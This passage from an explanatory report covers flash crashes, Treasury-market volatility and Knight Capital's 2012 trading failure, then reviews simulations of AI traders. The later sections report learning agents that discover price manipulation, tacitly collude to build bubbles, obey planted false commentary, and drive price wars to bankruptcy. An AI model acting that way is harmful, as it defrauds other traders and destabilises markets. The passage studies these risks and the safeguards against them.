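This seems to conflict with the staff report, in which arbitrage spread the fall from futures to shares. But both could be right if arbitrage programs first carried the selling into the stock market, then withdrew when prices moved so fast that the second half of a trade might fail. Their withdrawal would help explain why a market with so many potential buyers ran short of them. What made the programs withdraw remains uncertain, and a breakdown in arbitrage would lead to a crash only if there was other selling.

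Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormal levels of "order-flow toxicity", a measure of how likely market makers are to lose money to better-informed traders, in the hours before the crash. This could help explain why market makers were offering so little liquidity by 2:30, but not why prices collapsed at 2:41 instead of an hour earlier.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the May 2010 crash, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade.

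According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao's software kept four to six large sell orders in the book, a few price levels above the best offer, and moved them with the price. Other traders could see these orders, which were very unlikely to be filled. On 6 May, the software ran for more than two hours before the steepest part of the fall, with close to $200 million of sell orders. Prosecutors estimated that these made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders in the book.

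Fake offers of that size could mislead programs that read the order book. Suppose buyers are bidding for 100 contracts and genuine sellers are offering 75. The order imbalance is 0.14, and fake offers to sell another 25 contracts would bring it to zero. A program that relies on the imbalance would then buy less, and a market maker might lower its bids.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge sentenced him in 2020 to time served and a year of home confinement. The CFTC claimed only that his orders contributed to an imbalance that was one of the conditions behind the May 2010 crash, and his plea did not establish that he caused it.

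There are good reasons to doubt that he played the main part. His $200 million in orders amounted to about 3,600 contracts, almost none of which traded, compared with 75,000 for the fund company's program. He had switched the software off by about 2:40, just before the worst minutes. The CFTC also accused him of using it on more than 400 other days, none of which ended in a comparable crash. His orders may have weakened an already fragile market, but nobody can tell by how much.

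### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

On 15 October 2014, the prices of US Treasury securities, the federal government's bonds and other debt, rose rapidly and fell back without an obvious cause. Staff from five US agencies analysed the episode in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015).

Traders usually describe these markets by yield, the annual return a buyer would earn at the current price. The yield falls when the price rises. They measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

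At 8:30 a.m., the government released retail sales figures that were slightly worse than expected. Based on the previous two years, the surprise should have lowered the ten-year yield by about 2 basis points, but the yield fell 11 basis points in the next 25 minutes. One likely reason is that many investors had bet on rising interest rates and were getting out of those bets.

An hour later, without any news, the ten-year yield dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% between 9:33 and 9:39, and by 9:45 it was back at 1.99%. A 16-basis-point drop corresponds to a price rise of roughly 1.4% for a ten-year note, which is small next to the crash of 2010 but very large for an asset that investors buy for safety. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 37 basis points and ended only 6 below the previous close. Its daily range had been wider only three times since 1998, each time after important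 policy news.

In October 2014, unlike in 2010, trading never stopped, and the platforms that the agencies studied did not cancel any trades. The electronic platforms where dealers traded the securities themselves had no circuit breakers. The price still turned around in minutes, which is one reason to be careful about crediting the five-second pause with the 2010 recovery.

### Automated firms on both sides

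The agencies could see which firm had sent each order on the main platforms. They compared 15 October with 16 other days, four of them volatile, to check whether a suspicious pattern was unusual.

The busiest participants were principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely through automated programs. They did more than half of the trading that day, about their usual share. While prices shot up, their share rose to 73.5% for the ten-year note and 68.4% for ten-year futures. The market depended on very few of these firms, and the ten busiest of the 37 did 94% of the group's trading in the securities themselves.

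These firms both amplified and dampened the price move. Some of their programs bought aggressively as prices rose, while others sold to those buyers through resting limit orders, as market makers do. The purchases and sales were nearly equal, so the firms' combined position hardly changed.

The agencies looked at individual algorithms and found that, during the rise, most of the aggressive buying increased positions that the programs already held. This buying was therefore probably not hedging by market makers, who would have been replacing what they had just sold. At least two kinds of strategy were at work, which the agencies would have missed if they had counted only each firm's total position.

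Liquidity was already low before the spike. The value of waiting orders fell sharply in the hour after the retail sales figures were released, and between 9:30 and 9:45 it was about 20% of its average for that time of day. The trading firms kept the gap between their buying and selling prices small but offered much smaller quantities. Banks quoted much wider gaps and at times offered almost no Treasury securities for sale.

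### Self-trading and orders that never traded

Some firms were trading with themselves. In a self-trade, the same firm is both buyer and seller, so the security does not change owners. This can happen by accident when a firm runs several programs. One might accept an offer that another posted.

Self-trades made up 14.9% of trading in the ten-year note while the price was rising and 1.2% while it was falling. In ten-year futures, the figures were 11.5% and 4.8%. On the comparison days, self-trades averaged 5.6% of trading in the note and 2.7% in futures. While the price was rising, self-trades in the note also added about $160 million to the excess of buyer-initiated over seller-initiated trades, close to a fifth of the total.

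Self-trading, like the hot-potato trading of 2010, raises volume without bringing in a new investor. A program that follows volume or counts aggressive purchases could respond to it as if it were real demand. The U.S. Department of the Treasury and the other agencies could not tell whether this happened. Self-trading can be illegal when it is meant to deceive, but the agencies made no finding on whether any of these self-trades were illegal.

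The agencies found other signals that may have set off automated reactions. At about 9:34, a few firms that traded very little that day cancelled a huge number of futures orders far from the current price. Messages peaked at around 40 per millisecond, and the exchange's computer took longer to process each one. Some trading programs monitor this delay and change their behaviour when it grows. The cancelled orders were too far from the current price to affect it directly, but the delay could have affected it through these programs.

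The spike also ended at about the same time as several large sell orders became visible. The futures exchange showed traders only the ten nearest price levels on each side, so these orders, mainly in 30-year futures, came into view only as prices rose, at about 9:39. The price never reached most of them. This fits the idea that programs react to the appearance of supply before anyone trades, but it doesn't prove that the orders caused the turn.

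### The missing trigger

The agencies found no mistyped order and no unusually large trade that could account for the spike. There were few stop-loss orders in futures, and they traded very close to their trigger prices. Just after the spike began, two market orders bought 3,000 and 2,100 ten-year futures, worth about $300 million and $210 million at face value. Liquidity dropped around both orders, and traders did not fully replace it. But orders of this size were common on the comparison days, when they generally did not move prices much.

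The trigger may have been in trading that the agencies' data did not cover, which included banks' direct trades with customers, interest-rate swaps and options. Some market participants suspected that dealers had to buy Treasuries to hedge against losses on options, which would have pushed prices up further, but the agencies had little data to test this. They described their findings as preliminary and concluded that no single cause was apparent.

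### Tracing a cascade to one actor

Chilton summarized the 2010 crash by saying there was "no one culprit". The inquiry into October 2014 supports a similar view with better comparison data. Blame can't be divided neatly among the participants, because their actions fed back on one another.

In the earlier example, three equal groups of programs turned a first fall of 0.10% into a total fall of 1.00%, but any two of them produced only 0.25%. Each group could truthfully say that the large fall also needed the other two. Yet removing any one group would have reduced the fall by three quarters, so each could be said to have caused 75% of it, and the three shares add up to 225%. Any attempt to divide the 2010 crash by percentage among the fund company, the high-frequency traders and Sarao has the same problem.

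Comparing the actions linked to these crashes with similar actions on other days shows that none of them reliably causes a crash. The fund company had sold just as many contracts before, Sarao had used the same software on hundreds of days, and traders regularly bought thousands of Treasury futures at once. Whether a crash follows depends on the state of the market, such as how many orders are waiting and how other programs will respond. Even so, changing a single program might have prevented the 2010 crash. If the fund company had again spread its sales over five hours, there would have been much less selling in the minutes when buyers were scarce.

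Investigators would face the same problem if an exploring agent started a cascade. An exploratory order of ordinary size would look like the thousands of others they examined and set aside. To recognize it, they would need the firm's record of what the order was meant to test.

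## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The disruption of 1 August 2012 is easier to explain than the flash crashes because a single program at one firm caused it. Knight Capital, a broker and market maker in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In the first 45 minutes of trading that day, its software bought and sold billions of dollars of shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million on them. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

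### The old code on the eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, took in customers' orders from other parts of the firm's system and split them into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. The SEC calls the original orders parent orders and the smaller ones child orders. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and each child order buys 100, the router has to stop after ten purchases, so the system has to keep count of the shares bought.

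SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, with a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence so that another application could use it. After that, Power Peg would no longer stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight didn't notice the fault because it didn't retest a function it no longer used. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a review of software failures, describes Power Peg as a test module, but according to the SEC, Knight had used it to fill orders.

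In 2012, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to open a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. Knight meant this code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that determines which function handles an order. A "yes" sent the order to the NYSE program on a server with the new code, but still started Power Peg on a server with the old code.

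SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers each day, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and the firm had no written procedure requiring it.

A new flag would probably have prevented the disaster even with one server left without the update, because it would not have triggered Power Peg in the old code. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would also have prevented the disaster.

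### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

While processing 212 customer orders, Power Peg made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 1,500 trades a second, and almost 19,000 for each customer order. The customers received what they had asked for, and the excess trades left Knight owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

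Knight had no procedures for an incident like this and relied mainly on its technology staff, who looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The fault was on the one server that lacked the new code, though their guess was reasonable because the code was the obvious recent change. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", and now they started Power Peg on the other seven servers too.

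The SEC concluded that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so disconnecting SMARS before looking for the cause would have saved Knight a great deal of money.

Knight's purchases and short sales were almost equal in value, so a general rise or fall in share prices would have cost it little. It lost money mostly because it bought at prices its own buying had pushed up, sold at prices its own selling had pushed down, and then had to get out of positions worth $6.65 billion. The loss was about 7% of that sum. Knight first estimated it at $440 million, and WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* gives later figures of $457.6 million in trading losses and $461.1 million in total.

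Knight's own share price fell from $10.33 to $2.58 in two days (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*). According to the Lincoln Daily News (2012), a group of financial firms then rescued Knight by buying a large stake at about $1.50 a share. One of them, the trading firm Getco, merged with Knight the following July. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of the orders they send.

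### Price moves in the affected stocks

In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%. The extreme case was Wizzard Software, a small company whose shares reached $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before, according to Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*. Large companies' shares also moved, with Harley-Davidson's briefly falling 12%.

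Other traders gained or lost by chance. An investor selling a stock that Knight was buying got an unusually good price, while another buyer of the same stock paid too much.

Some of the harm lasted longer than the trading. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that stocks in which Knight built up large positions moved by about 4% in the direction of its trades and became much less liquid. Prices and spreads took a day to return to normal, but large institutions' trading costs in these stocks stayed higher for more than a week. A regulator who looked only at spreads would therefore have thought the market had recovered much sooner than it did.

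The disturbance also reached the options market. *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity* (Linn and Kapadia, 2019) found that spreads for options on the affected stocks widened by as much as a third. Dealers who sell options often trade the underlying shares to protect themselves, so they charge more when they don't know what those shares will cost to trade.

This did not grow into a market-wide cascade. The S&P 500 ended the day down 0.3%, and the exchanges paused trading in only five stocks. Other traders may have amplified the price moves, since the fall in liquidity would have made each further order from Knight more costly. But Knight was doing most of the trading in the worst-hit stocks, which explains much of the price movement without any chain of reactions.

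The market was also lucky that Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts. The effects on a broad index would have mostly cancelled out, leaving arbitrage programs little price movement to pass on to index futures. If all 212 customers had been selling, Knight could have sold $6.65 billion of shares in 45 minutes, compared with the $4.1 billion of futures that the fund company sold in May 2010.

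The NYSE let nearly all the trades stand. It reviewed trading in 148 stocks, according to The Trade, and cancelled trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 in six of them. Only trades at least 30% away from the opening price qualified. In Wizzard, the cutoff was $4.68, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012), so the exchange cancelled any sale at $14 but not one at $4.60. The exchange's published cutoffs don't show how many trades it cancelled, but the number must have been a small part of the 4 million, because trades in more than 140 stocks stood.

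Knight asked the SEC to let it undo more of its trades, and the SEC refused. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, later said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses", as quoted in Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

### Controls that could not stop an order

Knight had a warning before the market opened. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the 9:30 opening, some customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system to send staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to find the fault after the opening either.

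The unwanted shares piled up in an account that held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight added an average of about $2.5 million of positions every second that morning, so an automatic limit would have tripped almost at once. A 7% loss on $2 million of shares would have been $140,000.

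Senior staff saw the account growing at the opening. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it had no connection to the software that sent orders. It gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so users had to know them already. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and showed wrong figures. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones were coming from.

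Knight also had a price check, which stopped customers' orders from being priced more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market. It did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 orders had. A better price check would not have helped much, because the problem was the number of orders. The average trade was for about 100 shares, and most of the orders would have looked unremarkable one at a time.

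The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. For the customer who wants 1,000 shares, such a check would block the next child order once the router had bought 1,000. Knight knew how to build automatic controls, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down when their profits or losses passed a limit, but it had never put a comparable control on SMARS.

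One reason is the way Knight reviewed its controls when the Market Access Rule came into force. The firm listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, which could not reveal missing ones. The review also did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

In October 2011, one of Knight's market-making desks tested its disaster recovery system over a weekend and mistakenly kept using the test data on Monday morning. Its program offered real shares at prices based on that data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed the system involved, for instance by making it stop quoting after a trade. It should also have asked whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, but it did not.

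Schapiro, in *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable*, attributed the 2012 failure to "basic technology 101 issues". She thought the size of Knight's loss would be a wake-up call for the industry, and it may well have been. But Knight already had a strong financial reason to avoid such a loss, and it had made only a narrow repair after an earlier loss of $7.5 million. The threat of losing money therefore seems a weak substitute for an automatic limit.

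### The same faults in a learning agent

Power Peg repeated a fixed action and learned nothing from it, so Knight's router was not exploring. But the case shows how much damage a program can do when the results of its actions don't reach the part that decides what to do next, and a learning agent depends on those results even more than a router does.

Suppose a learner may make ten trial purchases of 100 shares, and counts each one as finished when it receives a confirmation. If a software change cuts off the confirmations, the count stays at zero and the trials never end. This is the Power Peg fault in another form. Unlike Power Peg, the learner could also start raising its bids, if it treats a missing confirmation as an order that failed to trade and infers that its bids are too low. A limit on trials is therefore safer if it counts orders sent instead of results received, and if a separate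 program enforces it.

Knight installed the new software in stages, which is good practice because a fault in an early stage does limited harm and people have a chance to catch it. But the NYSE program did not begin until 1 August, so the updated servers presumably had no flagged orders to process before then, and watching them trade would have revealed nothing. Knight could have found the mistake in minutes by comparing the code on all eight servers.

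A learning agent needs both kinds of check. If a firm introduces the agent gradually during a calm month, the early stages reveal little about how it will behave when prices fall fast. Comparing code is also less informative, because two agents with identical code can behave differently after learning from different trades. The firm would also have to compare their learned weights and stored memories, or run both agents on the same test cases.

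Knight's old code was dangerous because the orders arriving in 2012 used its flag for a new purpose. Returning an agent to an earlier policy is similarly risky, because that policy may not suit a market where other traders have since changed their behaviour. If the agent's operators first cancel its open orders and disconnect it, they have time to find out which version is safe.

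## What AI traders do in simulated markets

Most of the evidence on how AI traders affect prices and each other comes from simulated markets, because researchers can rerun a simulated crash with one of the programs removed, which is impossible with a real crash. Many of the findings depend on the designers' choices about who else trades, how prices respond and what the AI traders know.

### Learning that it pays to move the price

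An exploring agent might discover that it can profit just by moving the price. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested this in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* with a single reinforcement learner that could buy and sell one asset over 21 steps. It had to start and finish with no holdings, so on average it could profit only from price changes that its own trades caused.

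In one model, each order permanently moves the price, and larger orders move it less per share. Suppose an order moves the price by the square root of its size, in cents. A trader who buys nine shares one at a time raises the price by nine cents but pays, on average, only four cents above the starting price. If she then sells all nine in one order, she gets nine cents above the starting price for each, because the order lowers the price only after it is filled. She makes a profit of 45 cents, and the price ends six cents higher than it began.

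The model also includes a trading cost that rises with the square of each order's size. In this example, the total cost is 90 times the charge on a one-share order, so the profit disappears once that charge reaches half a cent.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared the learner with a conventional trader who knew the right equations but had to estimate their parameters from the same amount of data. At intermediate volatility, the learner found profitable manipulation even with little training data and outperformed the conventional trader. At low volatility, the conventional trader did better because its estimates were almost exact. At high volatility, neither could find a profitable manipulation.

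This is good evidence that trial and error alone can lead a program to manipulation, since there was no other agent to copy or coordinate with. But this trick may not work in real markets, because it requires nine small purchases to move the price more than one large sale does, and to move it permanently. In the market data described earlier, the speed of execution hardly changed the price impact, which tended to fade.

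Other traders' reactions can also make manipulation profitable. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, Mizuta (2020) let an evolutionary search algorithm trade in an artificial market with trend-followers, who buy when prices rise. The algorithm found the "pump and dump", in which a trader pushes the price up and then sells to the trend-followers.

### Several learners at once

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two sets of experiments by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which several learners trade in the same market. In the first set, Q-learning speculators receive information about an asset's value and trade alongside a market maker, noise traders and long-term investors who ignore the information. A speculator earns more today by trading heavily on what it knows, but when all of them do so, they move the price against each other and earn less than they would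 if they traded less, as a cartel would.

The learners earned profits above the competitive level when the market had very little noise or a great deal of it, but not in between. With little noise, they learned to trade cautiously because a large price move led the others to trade aggressively.

When there was a lot of noise, bad luck led the AI traders to make smaller trades. Suppose a large trade earns $10 on average and a small one earns $8, and a learner gives each new result a weight of 10%. If its estimates are correct and one large trade then loses $90, its estimate for large trades falls from $10 to zero and it switches to small ones. It can discover the mistake only by exploring, and these algorithms explore less over time. A lucky result does less lasting damage because the learner repeats the trade and corrects its estimate.

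Goldstein calls the low-noise result "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise one "artificial stupidity". Both make the market less liquid and its prices less informative. More exploration late in training would presumably help in the high-noise case, which complicates any rule that simply requires firms to explore less.

### Bubbles built for trend-followers

The speculators in the second set of experiments can anticipate how a trade today will change the situation they face later. The market also contains investors who chase trends and arbitrageurs who have too few resources to correct prices fully.

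Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $102. Speculators who traded only on the news would stop buying at $102. The planning speculators keep buying until the price reaches $104. Trend-followers see the rise and push the price to $107, and the speculators sell to them as it falls back to $102. Goldstein reports that the learners found such strategies without communicating. In slides on the same work, Goldstein (2026) says the bubble ends in a crash-like reversal because the speculators unwind their positions together.

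*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons in its abstract why such coordination should be hard. Once the bubble is large, each speculator does better by selling before the others, so the plan tends to break down just before it becomes profitable. And if a speculator spoils the plan early, no large bubble forms, so the others can do little to punish it. The AI speculators overcame both problems with price-trigger rules more elaborate than those in the first set of experiments. Under these rules, a speculator infers from the price whether the others are keeping to the plan.

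The market became fragile when trend-following was strong. Trend-followers amplify price moves, and in earlier examples a random trade might trigger this feedback by chance. These speculators instead learn how others react and time their trades to exploit it. A market that would absorb an accidental shock could therefore still be vulnerable to learners that have had enough time to study it.

The result also depends on trend-followers continuing to trade by the same rules after they lose money. Real investors would probably trade less or change their rules, which would make the strategy less profitable.

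### Do language models trade alike?

Dou, Goldstein and Ji's speculators learn to coordinate by trading with each other, but language models may act alike from the start because developers train them on similar data in similar ways. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly seven models trade by giving them the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that the gap between price and value explained, since a sensible trader should buy an underpriced share. They then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

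More capable models were more similar in their leftover behaviour. Average scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test and whether the two models shared a developer together explained 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs. Sharing a developer made no clear difference by itself.

Averaging doesn't fully cancel correlated errors. Ross and colleagues estimated an error variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of about 0.010 for the average of a very large group, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. If the errors were independent, averaging 100 models would reduce the variance to 0.0002. If 100 agents' choices to buy or sell had a correlation of 0.48, their typical net flow would be about 70 orders, compared with 10 if they chose independently.

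The link with capability is less certain than the correlation. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the evidence is closer to seven data points. A weak model may also give erratic answers, which would lower its correlation with every other model even if it shared their biases. Several of the models were small, budget versions, so the trend may not continue among the strongest models.

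### True and false information

Ross and colleagues also had language models trade in a simulated market for 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each AI trader saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of that value. The other participants were a market maker and noise traders, who bought and sold at random.

The price stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced more of the noise traders. When all the traders were AI, the average error was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors were smaller with models that traded more heavily on each gap between price and value. Acting alike helped here because the agents were all correcting the same mistake.

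In another version, every agent received eight comments each round saying that the value estimate was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. At full AI participation, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's pushed the price toward the true value, compared with 100% for all three when the comments were neutral.

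Some of this result follows directly from agents believing the comments. When the true value jumps to 120 and the price is still near 100, an agent that believes the comments puts the value below 100 and sells. The experiment therefore tests whether agents obey a false instruction at least as much as it tests how they reason about markets. Each simulation also used only one model, so the experiment doesn't show how much mixing different models would help.

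### Why low herding and high correlation can coexist

Hansen and Lee (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino with four language models and averaged the results. In the original experiment, 32 financial professionals traded in turn. Each received a private hint about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done.

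Herding here means ignoring one's own hint to follow the crowd, which can be rational. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good or bad, and each trader gets a hint that is right 70% of the time. Two traders with good hints have bought, and the third gets a bad hint. The bad hint cancels one of the good ones, which leaves a 70% chance that the asset is good. If the price hadn't changed, the third trader should buy as well, and so should everyone after that, but a rising price makes following less attractive.

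The AI traders acted on their private hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the human professionals. They ignored their hints and responded to earlier trades in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When they did so, they usually traded against the trend. They relied on their hints too much, given how much they could have learned from others' trades. With extra guidance on how to maximise profit, they followed the crowd when that was profitable, though not readily.

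In one variation, Hansen and Lee used red to signal good news and green to signal bad news, and the models made very few rational decisions. In a real market, an oddly labelled data feed might mislead many agents in the same direction.

Hansen and Lee also cite an experiment by Henning and colleagues (2025) in which AI traders mostly kept prices near the asset's fundamental value, with little sign of large bubbles. The traders knew the expected dividends and the interest rate, which let them calculate what the asset was worth. Investors in a new technology company don't have these figures, so bubbles seem more likely there.

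These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, because traders can ignore each other and still make the same trade. Hansen and Lee give each agent its own hint, which builds in some disagreement, whereas Ross and colleagues give every agent the same scenario or the same commentary. Which experiment is closer to reality depends on how much information firms' agents have in common, and all of them see public prices and news.

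Instructions can also make agents more or less similar. Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a stock market in which language models reliably followed the strategies in their prompts, acting as value investors, trend-followers or market makers. Two firms that use different models but write similar prompts could therefore end up with similar traders. A finding that AI traders herd less than people applies only to agents with instructions similar to those tested.

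### Selling by millions of AI advisers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates what might happen if AI agents managed the savings of millions of people. Kohli calls these agents collectively the "agentic wealth layer". Each agent forms a view of 20 large American shares, checks its client's risk and trades. Half the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve their holdings after the client has lost more than 15%. Returns come from 33 years of real data, plus the agents' own effect on prices.

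Agents that use a few AI models have fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. Kohli assumes that 60% of the variation in agents' views comes from the models and the rest from clients' circumstances. Of the models' part, 48% is common to all providers, a figure taken from Ross and colleagues. The remaining 52% is shared only by agents with the same provider. At current chatbot market shares, where one provider has 80.5% of usage, two randomly chosen clients have a 66% chance of using the same provider. The correlation between their agents' views is then

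0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

Dividing 1 by 0.49 gives about 2, so millions of agents have roughly as many independent views as two investors.

Kohli's liquidation multiplier is the loop-gain formula applied to these agents. Suppose they own 10% of the market, and half of them follow a rule that shrinks a position by $3 for every $1 lost. The price fall accounts for $1 of that reduction, so the agent sells $2 of shares. After a 1% fall, these sales come to 0.1% of the market's value. If the sales lower prices by another 0.3%, the loop gain is 0.3 and the total fall is 1.43%. The gain rises in proportion to the agents' share of the market, so in this example it would reach 1 at a share of 33%.

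That threshold exists only if price impact is proportional to the amount sold. The full simulation uses a version of the square-root rule, under which each additional sale moves the price less. Kohli tested cases where agents held between 1% and 15% of the market and found no share at which selling became explosive. The tail loss did rise with the agents' share, from 0.62% when they held 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Tail loss here means the fall in the index, caused by the agents' own trading, that was exceeded in only the worst 1% of five-day periods.

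Tail losses from the AI agents were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those from an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed clients monthly, on staggered dates. Most of the danger seems to come from many agents selling at the same time, with later rounds of reactions adding little. In 240 varied simulations, Kohli's index forecast tail losses equally well with and without an estimate of loop gain.

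### Which safeguards reduced the losses

Kohli tested each safeguard on the same clients, views and underlying returns, so chance differences between runs cannot explain the results. Agents held 5% of the market.

| Measure | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | No clear change |
| Much more personalised views | Up 6% |
| Heavy random noise added to each agent's view | Up 12% |
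| Spreading each trade over five days | Down 24% |
| Limiting agents' total trading on busy days | Down 35% |
| Varying the settings of agents' risk rules | Down 52% |
| The last three measures together | Down 63% |

Using more providers did not help because differences of opinion mostly lead agents to sell one company's shares and buy another's. The whole market falls only if agents sell everything at once, and their risk rules can make them do that regardless of what they think of particular companies.

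The best safeguard also depends on which rule the agents follow. When all the agents reacted to volatility, varying their settings reduced the tail loss by 65%, compared with only 19% for slower trading. When they all reacted to losses, slower trading reduced it by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients' portfolios already differed, so they reached the loss limit at different times.

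Having more providers limited the fall in prices when one of them failed. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days. Prices fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents and by 0.19% when it served 10%. False news that reached every provider lowered prices by a little over 1.2%, regardless of the number of providers.

In a replay of the 2020 crash, trading by agents holding 10% of the market deepened the overall fall by 8.6 percentage points. The three measures combined reduced this to 2.5 points, though with wide uncertainty. In a replay of 2008, the agents slightly raised the lowest point, because they had sold early and were buying again by then. These figures are best treated with some caution, because real prices in 2020 already included selling by funds that react to volatility, and the replay adds a second group of such sellers.

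The limit on busy days works like a circuit breaker for AI agents only. Once their combined trading reaches 20% of a normal day's volume, the breaker caps it at 10%. Operating the breaker requires knowing the combined total, but firms do not want to reveal their clients' trades. Kohli proposes that each firm add up its own clients' trades and combine the sum with other firms' through a cryptographic method that reveals only the overall total. The system then adds random noise so that nobody can work out what any one client did.

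The noise hardly matters in a large population, because correlated trading grows with the number of clients while the noise needed to hide one client stays the same. With 10 million clients, the private breaker reduced the tail loss by 41%, as much as a breaker that used the true total. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the reduction was 24%, and false alarms triggered the breaker on an extra 23% of days.

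Using all three measures together reduced the tail loss by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, including different price-impact rules. But the simulated agents follow fixed rules and never learn. Real agents might rush to trade before the limit applied, or learn to sell ahead of slower agents. Kohli also leaves out investors who would anticipate the agents' trades and could soften the falls or make them worse.

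### Price wars in Agent Bazaar

AI agents can damage a market that involves no financial trading. In The Crash, a game from *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five firms run by language models compete to sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with 500 in cash, pays 1 for each item and has overheads of 2 a day. Every customer compares a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market permanently.

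When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, along with 67% of those run by GPT 5.4. The firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then charged about three and a half times their cost per item. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and they charged about twice their cost. Each figure covers only 15 firms, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 87% and zero is unlikely to be luck.

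Karten and colleagues then added "stabilising firms", which were instructed never to sell below cost. When each customer saw only one firm, three stabilising firms out of five kept bankruptcies to 20% or less for every model. When customers compared three firms, most of Gemini's firms survived only if all five were stabilising, and GPT's bankruptcy rate was above 80% with three stabilising firms, higher than with none. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed for every model, even if all five were stabilising.

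The rules of the game may explain that last result. If every customer sees every price, the cheapest firm makes all the sales, even when nobody charges less than cost. A firm that sells nothing loses 2 a day, so its 500 lasts at most 250 days. Better pricing instructions can't keep four firms in business if they have no customers. Some of these bankruptcies may therefore come from an extreme form of competition that few real shops face, rather than from a cascade of price cuts.

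Training worked better than instructions, at least in the same simulated markets. Karten and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, against fixed copies of an untrained model and gradually removed the stabilising firms as it improved. They did the same in a second market, where buyers had to detect fraudulent sellers. The trained model's combined score for stability, honesty, customer welfare and profit was higher than that of every larger model they tested. A business that cares mainly about profit would have less reason to train its agent this way. Because the opponents were fixed, the experiments don't show what happens when all the firms keep learning from each other.

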